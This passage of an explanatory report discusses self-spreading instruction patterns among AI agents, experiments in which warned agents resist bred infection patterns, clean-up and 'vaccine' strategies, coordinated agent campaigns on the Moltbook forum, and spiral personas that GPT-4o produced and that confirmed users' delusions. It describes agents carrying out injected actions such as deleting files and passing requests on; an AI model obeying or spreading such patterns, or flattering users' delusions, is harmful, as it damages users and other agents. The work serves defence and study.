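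Those patterns had been bred on agents without a warning, so the team tried breeding new ones against warned agents. It tested more than 150 over 15 generations. The language model that revised the patterns could read the full record of each meeting with a warned agent. None of the patterns spread beyond the first new agent, and most didn't infect even that one. One version of the advertising pattern infected a first agent about 5% of the time.

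In a few cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on. The warning therefore protects the population better than it protects each agent. If the action is deleting a user's files, the user still loses them, even though the agent doesn't spread the pattern.

Papadopoulos and colleagues have a good explanation for why the protection held up. In their experiments, a pattern lasted only if it contained a clear request for each agent to pass it on, and the warning was about that request. A pattern can get past a filter that looks for old text if its wording, story and requested action change, but it can't spread without the request to pass it on.

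By the same explanation, the protection might fail against patterns that spread in subtler ways. The team's search tended to produce patterns that openly ask for copies, so the result is weak evidence about subtler ones. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to disregard its rules) might also defeat the warning. The test against newly bred patterns covered only action patterns and only Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues still think defenders have the advantage, because they could answer a new trick with a small change to the warning.

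A developer could also train this wariness into a model. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if it always had the warning, because it treats self-spreading ideas as harmful in general. Such training would be more like an automatic update, since it would reach every product that runs on the model, even if the product's makers had never heard of the problem.

None of this would do as much against spiral personas, because people did much of the copying. A line in a chatbot's instructions could make it less willing to write a Reddit post that spreads the persona, but it doesn't make the chatbot's user more sceptical of such a post.

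### Cures and clean-ups

Warned agents also cured many of the carriers they met. One cured agent wrote itself a note somewhat like the warning. It listed the pattern's tricks and credited the agent that had caught the pattern. It also advised its own later sessions to consult others when unsure and to assume that their files could be compromised.

A cure that passes between agents could reach places the company has forgotten about, but it is also a self-spreading idea and calls for some caution. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted the harmful Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks too.

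Without warnings or cures, a company would have to clean up nearly everything at once. Papadopoulos and colleagues worry that after a pattern has infected a large share of agents, any carriers the company misses could reinfect the rest. Suppose the company resets 990 of 1,000 carriers. If the number of carriers doubles every day, the remaining ten will become 1,000 again in less than a week. A reset agent has no memory of the pattern, so unlike a person who has survived smallpox, it is as easy to infect as before.

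A warning would change this calculation. If R is 2 and more than half the agents have an effective warning, each carrier infects fewer than one other on average, so the spread from any carriers the company misses should die out. Papadopoulos and colleagues also note that a "vaccine" of this kind could remove the need to reset everything together.

Where R is already below 1, removing the source is enough to stop the spread. In one campaign on the Moltbook forum, seven accounts posted at matching intervals, asking agents to write in one section of the site and to repeat the request. Other agents stopped posting for the campaign soon after these accounts did, so blocking the seven would have had the same effect. A promotion for the forum's lobster-themed religion lasted a little longer after its main poster slowed down, though some of that may have come from people who had heard about it elsewhere.

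### After GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o, the model behind most reported spiral personas, from ChatGPT twice. It first removed the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) announced the second removal on January 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it took place on February 13. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software, but the dated versions available to them were from 2024, before the surge in personas.

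Withdrawing a model does more than deleting a persona, because it removes a source of new personas. But the users remain, along with their saved texts and whatever they wanted from the personas.

Some of those users looked for substitutes. Three days before the second withdrawal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* on people trying to recreate the model. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* describes users moving their chatbot companions to Anthropic's Claude, which offered no guarantee of permanence either, as Anthropic had already retired some older models. These reports show that a character can outlast its model, but they don't show that the recruiting continued, because most companions are not spiral personas.

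The best-documented case that survived is a commercial product. Pollak's *Spiralware* follows a persona called The Architect, which the entrepreneur Robert Edward Grant introduced in early 2025 as a free custom version of ChatGPT. It spoke in much the same style as the spiral personas and told users about their past lives. Grant later moved it to his own platform, and it then became a paid feature of Gaia, a streaming service.

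Pollak, who studies delusions associated with AI, found a market of similar apps that offer named spiritual guides, long-term memory and daily rituals. Their makers seem to have chosen these features with little coordination, so this is another case of repeated invention. Pollak doesn't think all the apps are harmful, but people can now use various models to deliberately build something like what GPT-4o produced unasked. Withdrawing GPT-4o did not remove the demand for such products.

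Nobody appears to have published an estimate like Lopez's for any date after February 2026, so the number of spiral personas that remained after then is unknown. Informal impressions are that new cases became rarer.

The February withdrawal would be a poor test anyway, because by then only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. August 2025 is a better test, because free users lost the model for good that month while paying subscribers soon got it back. If GPT-4o itself was keeping the personas going, new cases should have continued mainly among subscribers until February. OpenAI could check this in its records, but it would have to account for the people most attached to GPT-4o also being the most likely to pay for it.

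### What broad measures cost

The AutoRun change caused little disruption because it was narrow. It applied to USB drives and similar devices but not to discs, and people could still open the files on a drive themselves. Measures against self-spreading AI patterns could disrupt much more, since they might restrict memory and open communication, which are a large part of what makes agents useful.

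Some of them could be narrow too. Because patterns spread best from the instruction file that an agent loads at every start, a developer could lock that file and let the agent keep notes elsewhere. The agent could then no longer revise its standing instructions, so a person would have to. Nobody has tested how well this works or how much it would slow agents down.

Warnings are easy to add, but they can make agents suspicious of honest requests. An agent handing over a project may have good reason to ask the next one to save some instructions and pass them on. One warned agent apologised to its partner in case it had mistaken a genuine systems test for an attack. Its suspicion was correct, but other agents will sometimes be wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues called their 2025 chemical-plant study *Multi-Agent Security Tax* because security can reduce agents' ability to work together.

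Making models less warm and agreeable might reduce the harm from personas, but many users would object. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled a ChatGPT forum after GPT-5 replaced the older models. Some came from people whose work depended on the older models. According to OpenAI, the users who asked for GPT-4o back preferred its warmth and conversational style, and some needed more time to move creative work to another model.

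OpenAI gave in, and says that this feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. A chatbot can be warm without confirming people's delusions, so a company could try to train away the confirmation and keep the warmth. If it removes both, it may soon have to restore both because users miss the warmth, whereas few Windows users are likely to have missed AutoRun on their USB drives.
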